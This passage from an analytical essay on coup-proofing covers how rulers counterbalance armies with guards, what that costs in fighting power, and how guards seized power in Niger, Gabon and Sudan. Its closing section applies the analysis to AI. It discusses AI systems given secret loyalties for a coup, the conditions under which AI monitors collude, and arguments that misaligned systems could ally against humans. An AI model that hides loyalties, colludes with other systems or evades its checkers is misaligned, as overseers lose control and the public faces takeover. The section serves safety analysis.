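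One way around the problem is to look at forces that rulers inherited. France set up paramilitary units throughout its colonies, and many governments later used them against their own armies. These units existed before independence, so they could not have been created in response to plots against later presidents. Former French colonies have also tended to counterbalance more heavily since independence, so if counterweights strongly deterred coups, these countries should have had fewer attempts than similar ones elsewhere. Gassebner and colleagues included French colonial origin among their 66 factors. On average, it was associated with slightly more attempts, but the relationship was not robust. The comparison is crude because former French colonies differ from other countries in many ways, and some of their rulers could also call on French troops.

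## War records: what counterbalancing costs in fighting power

Fighting a war and staging a coup require many of the same abilities. Officers have to trust one another, share information and move several units at once without waiting for permission from the capital. A ruler who makes this harder for plotters also makes it harder for his commanders. Some of the lost fighting power comes from dividing the forces, and some from the purges and loyalty-based appointments that usually accompany it.

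### Separate commands and separate equipment

A modern attack combines tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft. Gunners have to stop firing just before their own infantry arrives, and pilots need to know where friendly troops are. Units learn this by training together under a commander who can give orders to all of them. A counterweight has its own chain of command, and the ruler has good reason to keep its officers away from the army's exercises, where plotters from the two forces could meet without arousing suspicion.

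In *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, Powell (2014) describes how the services in Mobutu's Zaire communicated so badly that the air force bombed its own country's soldiers shortly before the 1977 war in Shaba province. Iraq had a similar problem. Its chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

Rival forces also compete with the army for money and weapons. Quinlivan found that individual guard units could be very good because they had better pay, longer service and newer equipment, but it was difficult to get that equipment where the country needed it.

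Egypt and Syria each received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union shortly before they attacked Israel in October 1973. Egypt gave its new tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to its Republican Guard and two other formations held in reserve, so the three infantry divisions that made the first assault did not have them, though that assault was carefully planned and had the advantage of surprise. The guard joined later as a single brigade in a battle between divisions. It seems to have lost many of its T-62s in one attack on the third day, and the Israelis rated its performance "very mediocre". Fear of a coup may not fully explain how Syria assigned the tanks, since it also meant to use its best tanks to exploit a breakthrough.

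A ruler can counterbalance the army without giving it worse equipment. Saudi Arabia has a large National Guard, but its frontline army routinely gets the best equipment in the kingdom.

### Officers chosen for loyalty

Purges, frequent rotation and political promotions would weaken even an undivided army. American advisers recorded these effects in detail in South Vietnam, where officers overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963. Talmadge (2016) uses their reports in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* to show how Diem and a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, ran the army.

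The head of the American advisory mission complained in 1957 that the army was removing efficient officers from their posts. A South Vietnamese general later said that Thieu did not want good men in senior positions because they might mount a coup. In the first half of 1969, at the height of the war, 66% of the army's maneuver battalions did no training, and only 4% trained for a month or more. Under Diem, a secret party had placed so many informers on commanders' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staffs.

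Diem and Thieu also kept the airborne troops, marines and rangers under separate commands, so that if one force rebelled they could call on the others. The separate commands made it harder for the three to fight together, but they did not cause the bad promotions or the neglected training.

Talmadge doubts that many rulers would dare to rely on a counterweight alone and let the army promote its best officers and train as hard as it liked. Even a good guard might lose to a good professional army, so a ruler who seriously fears a coup usually weakens the army as well. The Soviet Union weakened its army even though its security police, the NKVD, had large forces, and Iran did the same even though it had the Revolutionary Guard.

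Quinlivan, by contrast, thought that coup-proofed regimes encouraged technical skill among their officers. The two may disagree less than it seems, because Quinlivan's evidence is that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria built military academies and staff colleges, while Talmadge is mainly concerned with live exercises. A regime can teach its officers in a classroom how to move a brigade and still not let them practice near the capital.

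McMahon and Slantchev's contest formula, x/(x + y), can separate these costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has forces with a total strength of 10 and faces an enemy of strength 8:

| Arrangement | Strength at the front | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One well-led army | 10 | 56% |
| Guard of 3 fights beside the army, but poor coordination costs a fifth of their joint strength | 8 | 50% |
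| Guard of 3 stays in the capital | 7 | 47% |
| No guard, but purges cost the army 30% of its strength | 7 | 47% |
| Guard of 3 stays in the capital and purges cost the army 30% of its strength | 4.9 | 38% |

In this case, keeping a guard at home reduces fighting power as much as a severe purge does. But the ruler can send the guard to the front within days if the war goes badly, while replacing experienced officers takes years.

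### Casualties in wars between states

In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) tested whether coup-proofed armies do worse in battle. As Sudduth explains, they measured effectiveness in each engagement by the number of attackers killed for each defender killed, so a higher ratio means a less effective attacker. The ratio was higher when the attacker had coup-proofed more heavily than the defender. Pilster and Böhmelt attribute this to poorer leadership, less initiative and weaker coordination between units.

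Their argument compares the two sides, so it predicts no advantage for either army when both are equally coup-proofed, however badly both fight. Their result is also about individual battles, and an army can do well in battle and still lose the war.

Sudduth treats the result as evidence about counterbalancing in particular. But rulers who divide their forces also tend to purge them and appoint loyalists, so a measure of divided forces may also reflect the damage those practices do. The type of government may matter too. Sudduth notes that autocrats coup-proof more than democratic leaders do, and cites Reiter and Stam's argument that democracies have better officers because their leaders can safely promote on merit.

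Casualties are also an uncertain guide to skill. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, notes that an army may suffer few deaths because it fights well or because it runs away. Suppose that determined defenders kill 100 attackers and lose 400 men, a ratio of 0.25 attackers killed per defender killed. If the defenders had surrendered almost immediately, after 10 attackers and 20 defenders had died, the ratio would have been 0.5. The attackers would then appear half as effective, although they had won far more easily.

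If rulers with badly divided armies avoid wars they expect to lose, battle records will leave out some of the weakest armies and could understate how much counterbalancing reduces fighting power. Using data for 1962 to 2000, Powell found that leaders at risk of a coup were more likely to start international disputes, but that strong counterweights weakened this tendency.

### Good units in weak armies

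Comparing units within one army removes differences in wealth, culture and type of government. Talmadge does this in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) as part of larger comparisons between North and South Vietnam and between Iran and Iraq. In both South Vietnam and Iraq, some units fought much better than others.

South Vietnam's 1st Division was stationed near the border with the North, too far from Saigon to be much use to coup plotters or to a president trying to stop them. It also faced some of the heaviest fighting in the country. Thieu gave the division to Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled commander with little interest in politics, who chose his battalion commanders for their records and held regular, realistic exercises. Talmadge judged the division almost indistinguishable from North Vietnamese units in how it performed at Hue in 1968, in Laos in 1971 and against the North's 1972 offensive.

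The comparison has limits. Truong had already proved his loyalty by suppressing a protest movement in the area in 1966, so Thieu did not have to choose between a loyal commander and a capable one. In 1975, when South Vietnam fell, the 1st Division fought no better than the rest of the army. Talmadge considers this probably the strongest evidence against her explanation.

North Vietnam's leaders interfered in their army just as much, but to make it fight better. Many senior officers were also party leaders, and the country had no history of coups, so the party could promote skilled officers and let them make decisions in battle. The damage to an army therefore comes from the particular controls that rulers use when they fear their officers, not from political control in general.

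### Iraq's Republican Guard

In Iraq, the Republican Guard, which served as the counterweight, improved more than any other force. When the war with Iran began in September 1980, Saddam Hussein kept the guard, then about one brigade, out of the invasion. Iraqi troops soon reached the Iranian city of Khorramshahr but could not take it. The regime hurriedly trained the guard brigade in urban warfare and sent it in with a special forces brigade, and Iraq captured the city on 24 October. Even then, Saddam sent one guard unit back to Baghdad to protect the government.

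For most of the Iran-Iraq War, Saddam chose officers for their loyalty, and he limited training and restricted communication between commanders. Iran's new rulers mishandled their army in similar ways. Talmadge believes this helps explain why the two countries fought to a stalemate from about 1982 to 1986, although Iran had three times Iraq's population and Iraq had more and better weapons.

In 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula in southern Iraq. Around the same time, Saddam began to promote the guard's officers based on skill and allow it much better training. After the meeting of March 1987, he expanded it from seven brigades to 28 by Quinlivan's count, or 25 by another count that Talmadge cites. He did this partly by taking competent officers from the army.

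Iraq used this force to win a quick series of battles. In the first half of 1988 it recovered almost all the territory it had lost in the previous five years, and in August Iran accepted a ceasefire.

Iraq had other advantages besides the change in the guard. The regular army had grown from 200,000 men in 1980 to 805,000 in 1987, and the United States was supplying some tactical intelligence. Iraq had also been using chemical weapons since 1983, but they had not ended the stalemate, so they cannot explain its later victories on their own. Comparing the guard with the army also exaggerates the benefit of better practices, because Saddam strengthened the guard and weakened the army by moving good officers from one to the other. This would have widened the gap between them even if Iraqi officers as a whole had become no more skilled. Iraq's victories nevertheless suggest that it gained more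 from concentrating those officers in the guard than it lost by taking them from the army.

Saddam had given up some protection against a coup to get a stronger army. A brigade of men from his home town could guard a palace but not defeat Iran. Twenty-eight brigades under capable officers could do much more against Iran, but would also have been much more dangerous if they had turned on him. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, argues that Saddam let part of his army become effective because Iran had come to seem more likely than his own officers to end his rule. After the war he went back to his old practices, and his forces fought badly in 1991 and 2003.

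Those later defeats are weaker evidence than the victories of 1988, because Iraq was fighting US-led coalitions, which would probably have beaten a well-run Iraqi army too. Saddam also still kept part of the guard at home. Its Baghdad Division apparently stayed in or near the capital throughout the 1991 ground war.

Standard lists of military forces, such as *The Military Balance*, often show Iraq with a single Republican Guard division throughout the war with Iran, because they count divisions rather than the brigades inside them. A statistical study based on such lists would record no change in Iraq's counterweight during the years when it grew most.

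### Can a ruler have both safety and competence?

Saddam's expanded guard did not overthrow him, and the 1st Division did not overthrow Thieu. This suggests that a ruler can stay safe and keep some fighting power by improving only selected units that are either far from the capital or bound to him in some other way. This works best against an enemy that a few good units can defeat, and one excellent division was not enough to save South Vietnam.

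The ruler must also feel safe enough to use his best troops. Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but not when it was low. He argues that coup-proofed states often have well-trained guard units that could fight rebels, but that rulers who fear a coup hesitate to send them away from the capital. If so, relying on such units may reduce a country's fighting power mainly when the risk of a coup is high.

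Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, found that leaders who had coup-proofed their armies tended to compensate for the armies' weakness by seeking alliances or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when they faced outside threats. But relying on an ally can prolong the army's problems. In South Vietnam, the United States tended to give more help when the army performed poorly, which reduced the pressure on leaders to improve the army.

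### The collapse of Assad's army

Syria's army collapsed in less than two weeks. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive in the northwest on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December, as Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia.

Coup-proofing had given Syria's army many of the weaknesses described above, including promotion by loyalty and sect, rival commands and a large gap between favored units and poorly equipped conscripts. But coup-proofing cannot easily explain why the army collapsed when it did, because Syria had been coup-proofed for half a century and the same regime had survived more than a decade of civil war.

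The main changes by 2024 were that the army had less outside support and was less willing to fight. Russian aircraft, Iranian advisers and fighters from Lebanon's Hezbollah had helped rescue Assad earlier in the war, but by late 2024 Russia was occupied in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Years of economic collapse had made Syrian soldiers' pay almost worthless, and Assad ordered a 50% raise a week into the offensive. The rebels had also become better organized. Coup-proofing probably did more to make Assad dependent on his allies than to cause the final defeat directly, although nobody can assign each cause an exact share.

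The behavior of Assad's favored units is harder to reconcile with the theory of counterbalancing. The Republican Guard and the 4th Armored Division, which his brother Maher commanded, had the most to lose under new rulers, but neither made a serious attempt to hold Damascus. Fear of losing its position can give a guard a reason to fight while the outcome is in doubt. By the time the rebels reached the capital, most of the regime's soldiers had already concluded that the regime would fall.

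## Guards that seized power and coups that became civil wars

Assad's guards failed him by not fighting. A guard can also overthrow the ruler it protects, and it is well placed to do so because its soldiers are already inside the palace.

### Commanders who used their position

Niger's presidential guard defended the palace in 2021, overthrew the president in 2023 and defended his successor in 2026. In March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum took office, the guard, commanded by General Abdourahamane Tiani, drove off soldiers attacking the palace. On 26 July 2023 Tiani's men detained Bazoum in his residence. The presidency announced that the army was ready to attack them, but an attack might have killed Bazoum and his family. The next day the army command declared its support for the coup, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly confrontation between the forces.

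Plotters who capture the ruler usually succeed, and Tiani already had the access to the ruler that most plotters have to fight for. A guard commander can capture the ruler without breaking into the palace or moving troops across the city, and armed guardsmen near the president alarm nobody. He also needs to recruit very few people beforehand, which keeps the risk of exposure low. The rest of the army then has to decide whether to fight over a ruler who is already a prisoner.

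In Gabon, officers went on television on 30 August 2023 to annul the presidential election, shortly after the election authority had declared that President Ali Bongo had won a third term. They confined Bongo to his residence. Their leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, commanded the Republican Guard. He had once been an aide to Bongo's father and was reportedly a cousin of the president. Officers of other services openly supported his coup, so the guard's position inside the palace probably mattered less than in Niger. Oligui won a presidential election in April 2025.

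A guard's fear of losing its position gives it a reason to resist coups, but can also turn it against the ruler it serves. In Niger in 2023, President Bazoum was reportedly considering replacing General Tiani, the commander of his guard, before Tiani overthrew him. In Mauritania in 2008, the president dismissed the former commander of his guard, General Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who overthrew him within hours. In Burkina Faso in September 2015, the presidential guard arrested the interim president days after an official commission had recommended dissolving it. That coup lasted only a week, because units of the army, which the guard was supposed to keep in check, marched on the capital and the guard gave way.

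More recent cases are less clear. Denis N'Canha, the officer who announced the takeover in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, headed the president's military office but spoke for a command drawn from the regular armed forces. In Niger, mutinous soldiers attacked the palace, the state broadcaster and an air base on the night of 28 August 2026. Moutila (2026), in *Niger*, says young officers from regional bases led them. A diplomat quoted by Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, said the guard held the palace and then retook the air base with Russian help. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) cautioned three days later that the public evidence did not yet show an organized plan to seize power. Still, the guard had earlier deposed a president who had never commanded it, and it fought hard for Tiani,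 its former commander.

De Bruin's finding that coups succeed less often against rulers with counterweights is an average, so it is consistent with these cases. But a ruler has to weigh the coups a guard defeats against those it might commit. In the example at the start, a guard cut the ruler's yearly risk of losing power from 2% to 1%. If the guard's commander had the same 84% chance of success as other plotters who capture the ruler, he could cancel that benefit by attempting a coup in 1.2% of years, or about once in 84 years.

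### Sudan's second army

*Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir* (Kurtz, 2024) describes how Sudanese rulers had set armed organizations against one another since Jaafar Nimeiri seized power in 1969. In 2013 President Omar al-Bashir created the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) out of Arab militias that had fought rebels and attacked civilians for him in the western region of Darfur. The intelligence service controlled the force at first, but a 2017 law put it under the president, and it became in effect his personal guard.

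The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, did not depend on Bashir for money, because the RSF traded in gold and sent large numbers of men to fight in Yemen for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Haydar had refused to join Rifaat al-Assad in 1984 because he owed his position to Syria's president, but Hemedti had much less reason to think he would lose everything if Bashir fell.

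In April 2019, after months of mass protests, the army, the intelligence service and the RSF jointly removed Bashir. Kurtz explains that they wanted to prevent an open confrontation within the security forces, which would have endangered the privileges of all of them. The prospect of fighting one another, which is supposed to deter rival forces from attempting a coup, gave these forces a reason to carry one out together.

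Their rivalry did offer civilians some protection. Security forces killed more than 120 people when they destroyed the main protest camp on 3 June 2019, but hundreds of thousands marched again on 30 June. Kurtz argues that the generals could not risk the sustained violence needed to crush the movement, because one force might have sided with the protesters against the other. In August the generals agreed to share power with civilians. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of the army, chaired the council at the top of the new government, with Hemedti as his deputy.

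Burhan and Hemedti worked together again on 25 October 2021, when their forces arrested the civilian ministers and took full control. Egypt's intelligence service had reportedly mediated between them in the weeks before. But the coup removed their common opponent. Burhan brought thousands of Bashir's former supporters, who regarded Hemedti as a traitor, back into the civil service and the courts. Hemedti began to seek the civilian parties' support. By one estimate, the RSF had nearly tripled its personnel in four years, so the army could no longer take it over just by replacing its leaders.

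The central dispute was over merging the RSF into the army, according to a paper on the war by the German research institute GIGA. The army first agreed to phase in the merger within ten years, but backed away from the plan in late March 2023. A merger would have ended Hemedti's independence, while delay would have left Burhan with a rival of about equal strength. Neither man could credibly promise to respect the other's interests later. Counterbalancing theory predicts that an army may strike before a new guard is ready. Sudan's war suggests that dismantling a large guard can be just as dangerous, because each side may want to attack before the other gains from the change.

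Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. In *Sudan's Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*, Matthews describes it as a failed coup by Hemedti. RSF troops captured the state broadcaster, blocked roads and bridges, and attacked the presidential palace, but Burhan escaped to army headquarters and could still command his forces. Kurtz is less certain that it was a coup. Kurtz writes that nobody knows who fired first and that some sources suspect army generals of acting to preserve their own power. If the army did start the fighting, the events were closer to a failed purge than a failed coup.

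Neither side in Sudan won quickly. Matthews points out that most counterweights are lightly equipped and could not fight across a whole country, but the RSF had about 100,000 men and bases throughout Sudan. Böhmelt and Pilster found the fewest coup attempts where two forces were about equally strong. Sudan had two such forces, but their similar strength made the conflict much harder to end once it began.

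The army recaptured the presidential palace on 21 March 2025 and declared full control of the capital five days later, according to ACLED's *Two years of war in Sudan* (2025). That October, the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. Fewer than 70,000 of the city's more than one million people remained in December 2026, according to Diarra (2026), *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan*. By August 2026 the RSF was also besieging El-Obeid, whose fall would open a direct route to the capital, according to CFR's *Civil War in Sudan*. In late November the RSF was slowly gaining ground in the southeast and the army in the west, according to Hendawi (2026), *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin*.

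There is no reliable death toll for the whole war. In 2024 the American envoy to Sudan cited estimates as high as 150,000. *Sudan Civilian Toll Nears 10,000, Group Says* (Diarra, 2026) reports that a protection group linked to the United Nations counted about 9,749 civilians killed from January to October 2026, more than half of them in the Kordofan region.

### When a coup meets a second army

Most coup attempts do not lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that an armed counterweight raises the risk that one will, as The Strategy Bridge reports. She attributes this to the counterweight's incentive to resist. Within a single army, one side usually collapses quickly, but a separate force has the weapons and organization to keep fighting and may do so even after the coup seems to have succeeded.

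De Bruin illustrates this with two coups in the Dominican Republic. In September 1963 officers overthrew the elected president, Juan Bosch, without bloodshed. Elías Wessín y Wessín, who commanded a separate force with its own tanks, helped organize the coup. The civilian junta that followed never established its authority over rival factions inside and outside the military, according to Country Studies' *Civil War and United States Intervention, 1965*. In April 1965 officers and civilians who wanted Bosch back rose against the junta, and its leader, Donald Reid Cabral, soon lost power.

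This time Wessín fought the coup. He acted too late to save Reid, but he kept the rebels from taking over unopposed. On his orders, aircraft bombed Santo Domingo and troops tried to enter the old city, but the rebels drove the troops back. *Dominican Revolt (1965)* describes the rebels as close to victory when the United States intervened on 28 April, while EBSCO's *Civil War of the Dominican Republic* reports that the military was gaining control as fighting continued.

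Comparing two coups in the same country removes many but not all differences. The rebels of 1965 had far more civilian support than the plotters of 1963, and they handed out weapons in the capital. Their uprising might have become a war even if Wessín had commanded an ordinary army brigade. The contrast also depends on which side he took, since his separate force helped make the first coup bloodless and the second violent.

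In a separate study of deaths during coups, De Bruin found that attempts against rulers with counterweights are not bloodier on average. This may seem to conflict with her finding on escalation, but the two measure different things. A count of deaths during a coup covers the attempt itself, usually a few hours or days, while most deaths in a civil war come later. Suppose there are 100 attempts against rulers of each kind, and each war kills 5,000 people after the coup:

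| | No counterweight | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths during the attempt | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts that become civil wars | 2 | 6 |
| Average deaths including the wars | 120 | 320 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how counterweights could greatly increase the expected number of deaths without making the typical coup bloodier.

Resistance can also save lives if plotters give up when they see it, as they did at Embakasi in 1982 and in Damascus in 1984. The lives saved this way could offset those lost when a guard turns a quiet takeover into a gunfight. Civil wars that grow out of coups are rare, so De Bruin's estimate of how much counterweights increase their number must rest on few events.

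### Rebellions that the guard does not fight

Counterbalancing may also contribute to civil wars that do not begin as coups. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, argues that leaders accept a greater risk of rebellion to protect themselves from their own officers. Officers are usually the more immediate danger. In data on leaders that Powell cites in later work, coups removed more than five times as many leaders as rebellions did.

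Powell tested the argument on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000, using the effective number of ground forces. With other factors at their median values, the estimated chance of a civil conflict beginning in a given year was 1.1% with one effective force, 1.8% with two, 3.2% with three and 5.9% with four. The relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level in four versions of the analysis and at the 10% level in three others.

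The rise from 1.1% to 5.9% is the difference between extreme cases. The median authoritarian regime in Powell's later study had only 1.6 effective forces, so a more typical comparison is between one force and two. His data also include any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and a violent coup can cause that many by itself. Powell controlled for coup attempts, and the odds that a conflict would begin were more than five times as high in years with a coup attempt. Some of that relationship may come from coups being counted as civil conflicts.

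In *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, Powell (2017) dealt with this problem by removing 38 events from the conflict data that were really coups. Using data from 107 countries, he found that coup-proofing goes with more civil wars only where the risk of a coup is high. He estimated that risk from income, growth, military spending, past coups and other factors. For a country with three effective forces, the estimated yearly chance of a new civil conflict was about 1.5% when a coup was very unlikely, 2.7% when the yearly probability of a coup attempt was 10%, and 5.8% when it was 20%.

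Powell also estimates that adding one effective force multiplies the odds of a new conflict by about 1.6 when the probability of a coup attempt is 10%, and by 3.5 when it is 20%. Both probabilities are well above average, so these figures apply to unusually insecure rulers. When the probability is close to zero, the estimated effect is a small reduction that chance could easily explain.

Iraq in 2014 fits Powell's explanation that such rulers keep their best troops at home. Its prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, had put an elite special operations force under his own control and expanded it from about 4,500 men to 10,000. In June, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. In August, facing pressure to resign and rumors of a coup, Maliki deployed elite troops around Baghdad to protect his position. At least at first, a rebellion in a distant province rarely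 threatens a ruler as directly as Iran had threatened Saddam.

The statistics cannot confirm this explanation because they show when conflicts began but not where the guards were. A high predicted risk of a coup may also indicate a weak state, where both coups and rebellions are more likely. Powell controlled for income and population but had no direct measure of how well a government ran its provinces. He also removed coups from the conflict data, which left out the events most like those De Bruin studied, so their findings describe different routes to civil war.

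### Fragmented forces in mass uprisings

Soldiers can also desert a ruler without joining a coup. During a mass uprising, units may defect to the protesters or rebels, as parts of the Sudanese army did in 2019. Such defection needs less coordination than a coup, and individual soldiers far from the capital can do it. Keeping the commanders of rival forces apart therefore does little to prevent it.

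*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) describes two studies from 2016 that reached somewhat different conclusions. Dahl found that counterbalancing made major defections more likely, because it creates grievances among soldiers and makes them harder to monitor. Lutscher found the fewest defections at a medium level of counterbalancing, and more at lower and higher levels.

Dworschak argued that the effect depends on why a government divides its forces. India, for example, has many security forces because it faces foreign armies and several insurgencies, and it has little reason to fear a coup. He expected specialized forces like these to be better at containing unrest, which would make their members less likely to conclude that the government was losing and change sides.

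His data covered 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. Where the risk of a coup was low, more fragmented forces had fewer defections. At very low risk, increasing fragmentation from the minimum to a moderate level cut the estimated probability of a defection in a given year of a campaign from 76% to 14%. At very high risk the relationship appeared to reverse, but this was less certain, with an estimated 83% probability that fragmentation increased defections.

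The drop from 76% to 14% overstates what most governments could expect, because it applies near the lowest coup risk in the data. The index also gives a higher score to forces of unequal size, on the reasoning that a small force beside a large army is more likely to be a specialist unit than a counterweight. But many presidential guards are also small forces beside large armies, so the index cannot distinguish them from specialist units, and the comparison depends on coup risk to do so.

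Tunisia shows why the treatment of each force may matter more than the number of forces. Under Habib Bourguiba, president until 1987, the army was well funded and trained jointly, while the interior ministry had its own forces for controlling unrest. The army resented having to help suppress uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but it obeyed. Bourguiba's successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and underfunded. When protests overwhelmed the police in 2011, he needed the army's help, but its soldiers weren't trained to control the crowds and had little reason to save him, so they abandoned him.

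## Arguments: would AI systems check one another or combine?

Proposals for AI systems that guard one another address two dangers. A person might use AI to seize power, or an AI system might defect on its own to pursue aims that nobody meant to give it. The most detailed proposals concern the first danger and draw directly on research about coups.

### Dividing military AI among suppliers and commanders

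*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. De Bruin was among the people who commented on Forethought's work. In mature democracies soldiers rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing those soldiers with autonomous weapons would remove this protection. A head of state might insist that the weapons obey him, which could look legitimate because he already commands the armed forces. An executive at an AI company might instead give the systems a secret loyalty to him, which they would conceal until he needed it.

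Forethought recommends that armed forces buy autonomous weapons from several manufacturers, so that no single one could supply enough weapons with secret loyalties to carry out a coup. This would achieve little if every manufacturer used the same company's AI to design its weapons, because that AI could plant the same loyalty in all of them. Forethought therefore wants the AI that designs and operates the weapons to come from several companies as well.

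Having several suppliers would not stop a head of state who controls all the weapons. For that case, Forethought suggests dividing command. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general would still have to work through human subordinates. Or orders to large groups of weapons could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Every weapon should also have a human-controlled off-switch that works whether or not the AI cooperates.

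Tom Davidson, who wrote the study with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, described a closer form of checking in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Two companies that had trained their systems separately could use each system to examine the other for secret loyalties. An army could also install both on the same robot, with one operating it and the other able to shut it down, so that a plotter who controlled only one system could not rely on the robot.

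A stricter rule would keep any single AI system from controlling close to half of the armed forces. The military could divide control among several companies' systems, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and a model developed within the military. One objection is that attackers could get in through the system with the worst security. Another is that the most capable system might persuade the others to join it in a coup.

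The first objection is correct about the number of weak points but leaves out how much each one matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being secretly disloyal. An army with one supplier then has a 5% chance that all its AI is disloyal. With four equal suppliers, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 19%, but the chance that two or more are is only about 1.4%, and even then they might serve different plotters. The army would be more likely to face a coup attempt but much less likely to have half or more of its AI disloyal. If the suppliers' systems share flaws because they use the same data or methods, several could be far more likely to fail together.

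A limit of half may also be too high, because limiting each system's share protects the government only if the remaining systems will fight. Coups have often succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army did nothing. Davidson argues similarly that if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% stayed inactive during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. By the contest formula used earlier, a plotter with 10% of the forces has a 10% chance of winning if all the others resist him, but a 67% chance if only another 5% do.

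### When collusion is difficult

Drexler's argument for mutual checking is about AI systems that answer questions, not ones that control weapons. He imagines people who need help from very capable systems but can't trust any one of them, so they ask several to propose answers and others to look for errors and deception. A false answer gets through only if every critic goes along with it. In the version on AI Prospects, he says the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

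Drexler lists the conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| How many must take part | Some are enough | All of them |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information moves through a few limited channels |
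| Decisions | Repeated, with actions that others can observe | Made once, with little that others can observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | All the systems know these circumstances | The systems lack shared knowledge of them |

He argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to create the conditions that make collusion harder. Several competing proposals give better answers than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A fixed model that handles each problem separately gives stable results and has no memory of earlier bargains.

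The number of systems a plot needs can matter more than the total number of systems. Suppose each of ten systems has an independent 50% chance of being willing to collude. A plot that needs all ten has about a 0.1% chance of being able to go ahead, while one that needs any three has about a 95% chance. A deceptive answer that any critic can expose is like the plot that needs all ten, because every critic must collude. A coup is closer to the plot that needs three, because plotters can do without most of the armed forces if the rest stay out of the way. Drexler's reasoning is therefore much stronger for a panel of advisers than for an army.

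It also weakens as AI systems do more than answer questions. When agents work on a project for days, keep notes and message one another, they make repeated decisions that other agents can observe. Their operators could restrict the messages and erase the notes, but that would make the agents less useful.

Regulators have tried to create similar conditions in markets. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012, and then all launched low-cost brands. Sealed bids discourage cartels because a member can undercut the agreed price before the others find out. Both examples support Drexler's list, although the French operators only had to respond to a competitor, not fight one.

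Some measures also interfere with one another. Idowu and colleagues warn that restricting communication may leave a system unable to report a plot it has been asked to join. Rulers who kept guards and army officers apart had other ways to hear from informers, and an AI system would similarly need a protected channel to people outside the group it was checking.

### Why capable systems might combine

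*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably kill everyone. Its companion website compares AI systems set against one another to a city of feuding sociopaths supposedly governed by a few children. The children can pay informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

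The website also says that choosing monitors is difficult, because a monitor has to be capable enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches, and a system that capable might betray its operators too. If people used untrustworthy systems to work out how to build a trustworthy superintelligence, those systems would have the most reason to combine just before the work was finished, because success would end their chance of gaining power. Army officers who expected Nkrumah's new militia to replace them had a similar reason to act before it was ready.

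*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers AI systems that have nothing in common except that their aims conflict with human ones. The essay describes two ways such systems might solve the commitment problem, which also keeps guards from trusting plotters' promises. They might inspect one another's code, then build a joint successor designed to pursue a weighted mixture of all their aims. Or they might reason so similarly that each could work out what the others would decide, and so join a conspiracy without communicating.

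The essay treats both as plausible but depends on neither. Its main argument is about how fast the parties can negotiate. In a hypothetical case, two rival colonial powers arrive in a tribe's territory, and a member of the tribe offers to help one against the other. The rivals hate each other, but they share a diplomatic language and meet far more often than either meets the tribe. They learn what the tribe is offering, make each other better offers and divide the land. Advanced AI systems might likewise exchange many proposals in the time a human committee takes to consider one.

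A reader replied that this overlooks systems whose aims partly match those of humans. Such systems might form a coalition around the human interests they share, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War, and the hostile systems would then have to form an opposing one. The objection is serious because the essay assumes that no system cares about people for their own sake. But a system that did would already be somewhat trustworthy, so its operators would have less need to balance hostile systems against one another.

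A conspiracy may also be easier to organize among AI systems than among soldiers. Thousands of copies of one AI model would behave much more like a single participant, and a company may run nearly everything on a few models with a common origin. Human plots become harder to keep secret as more people join, but for AI systems the relevant count would be closer to the number of distinct models than to the number of copies. If the models within each company were already cooperating, a conspiracy across the industry would need a deal among only a handful of parties, which people often manage to make.

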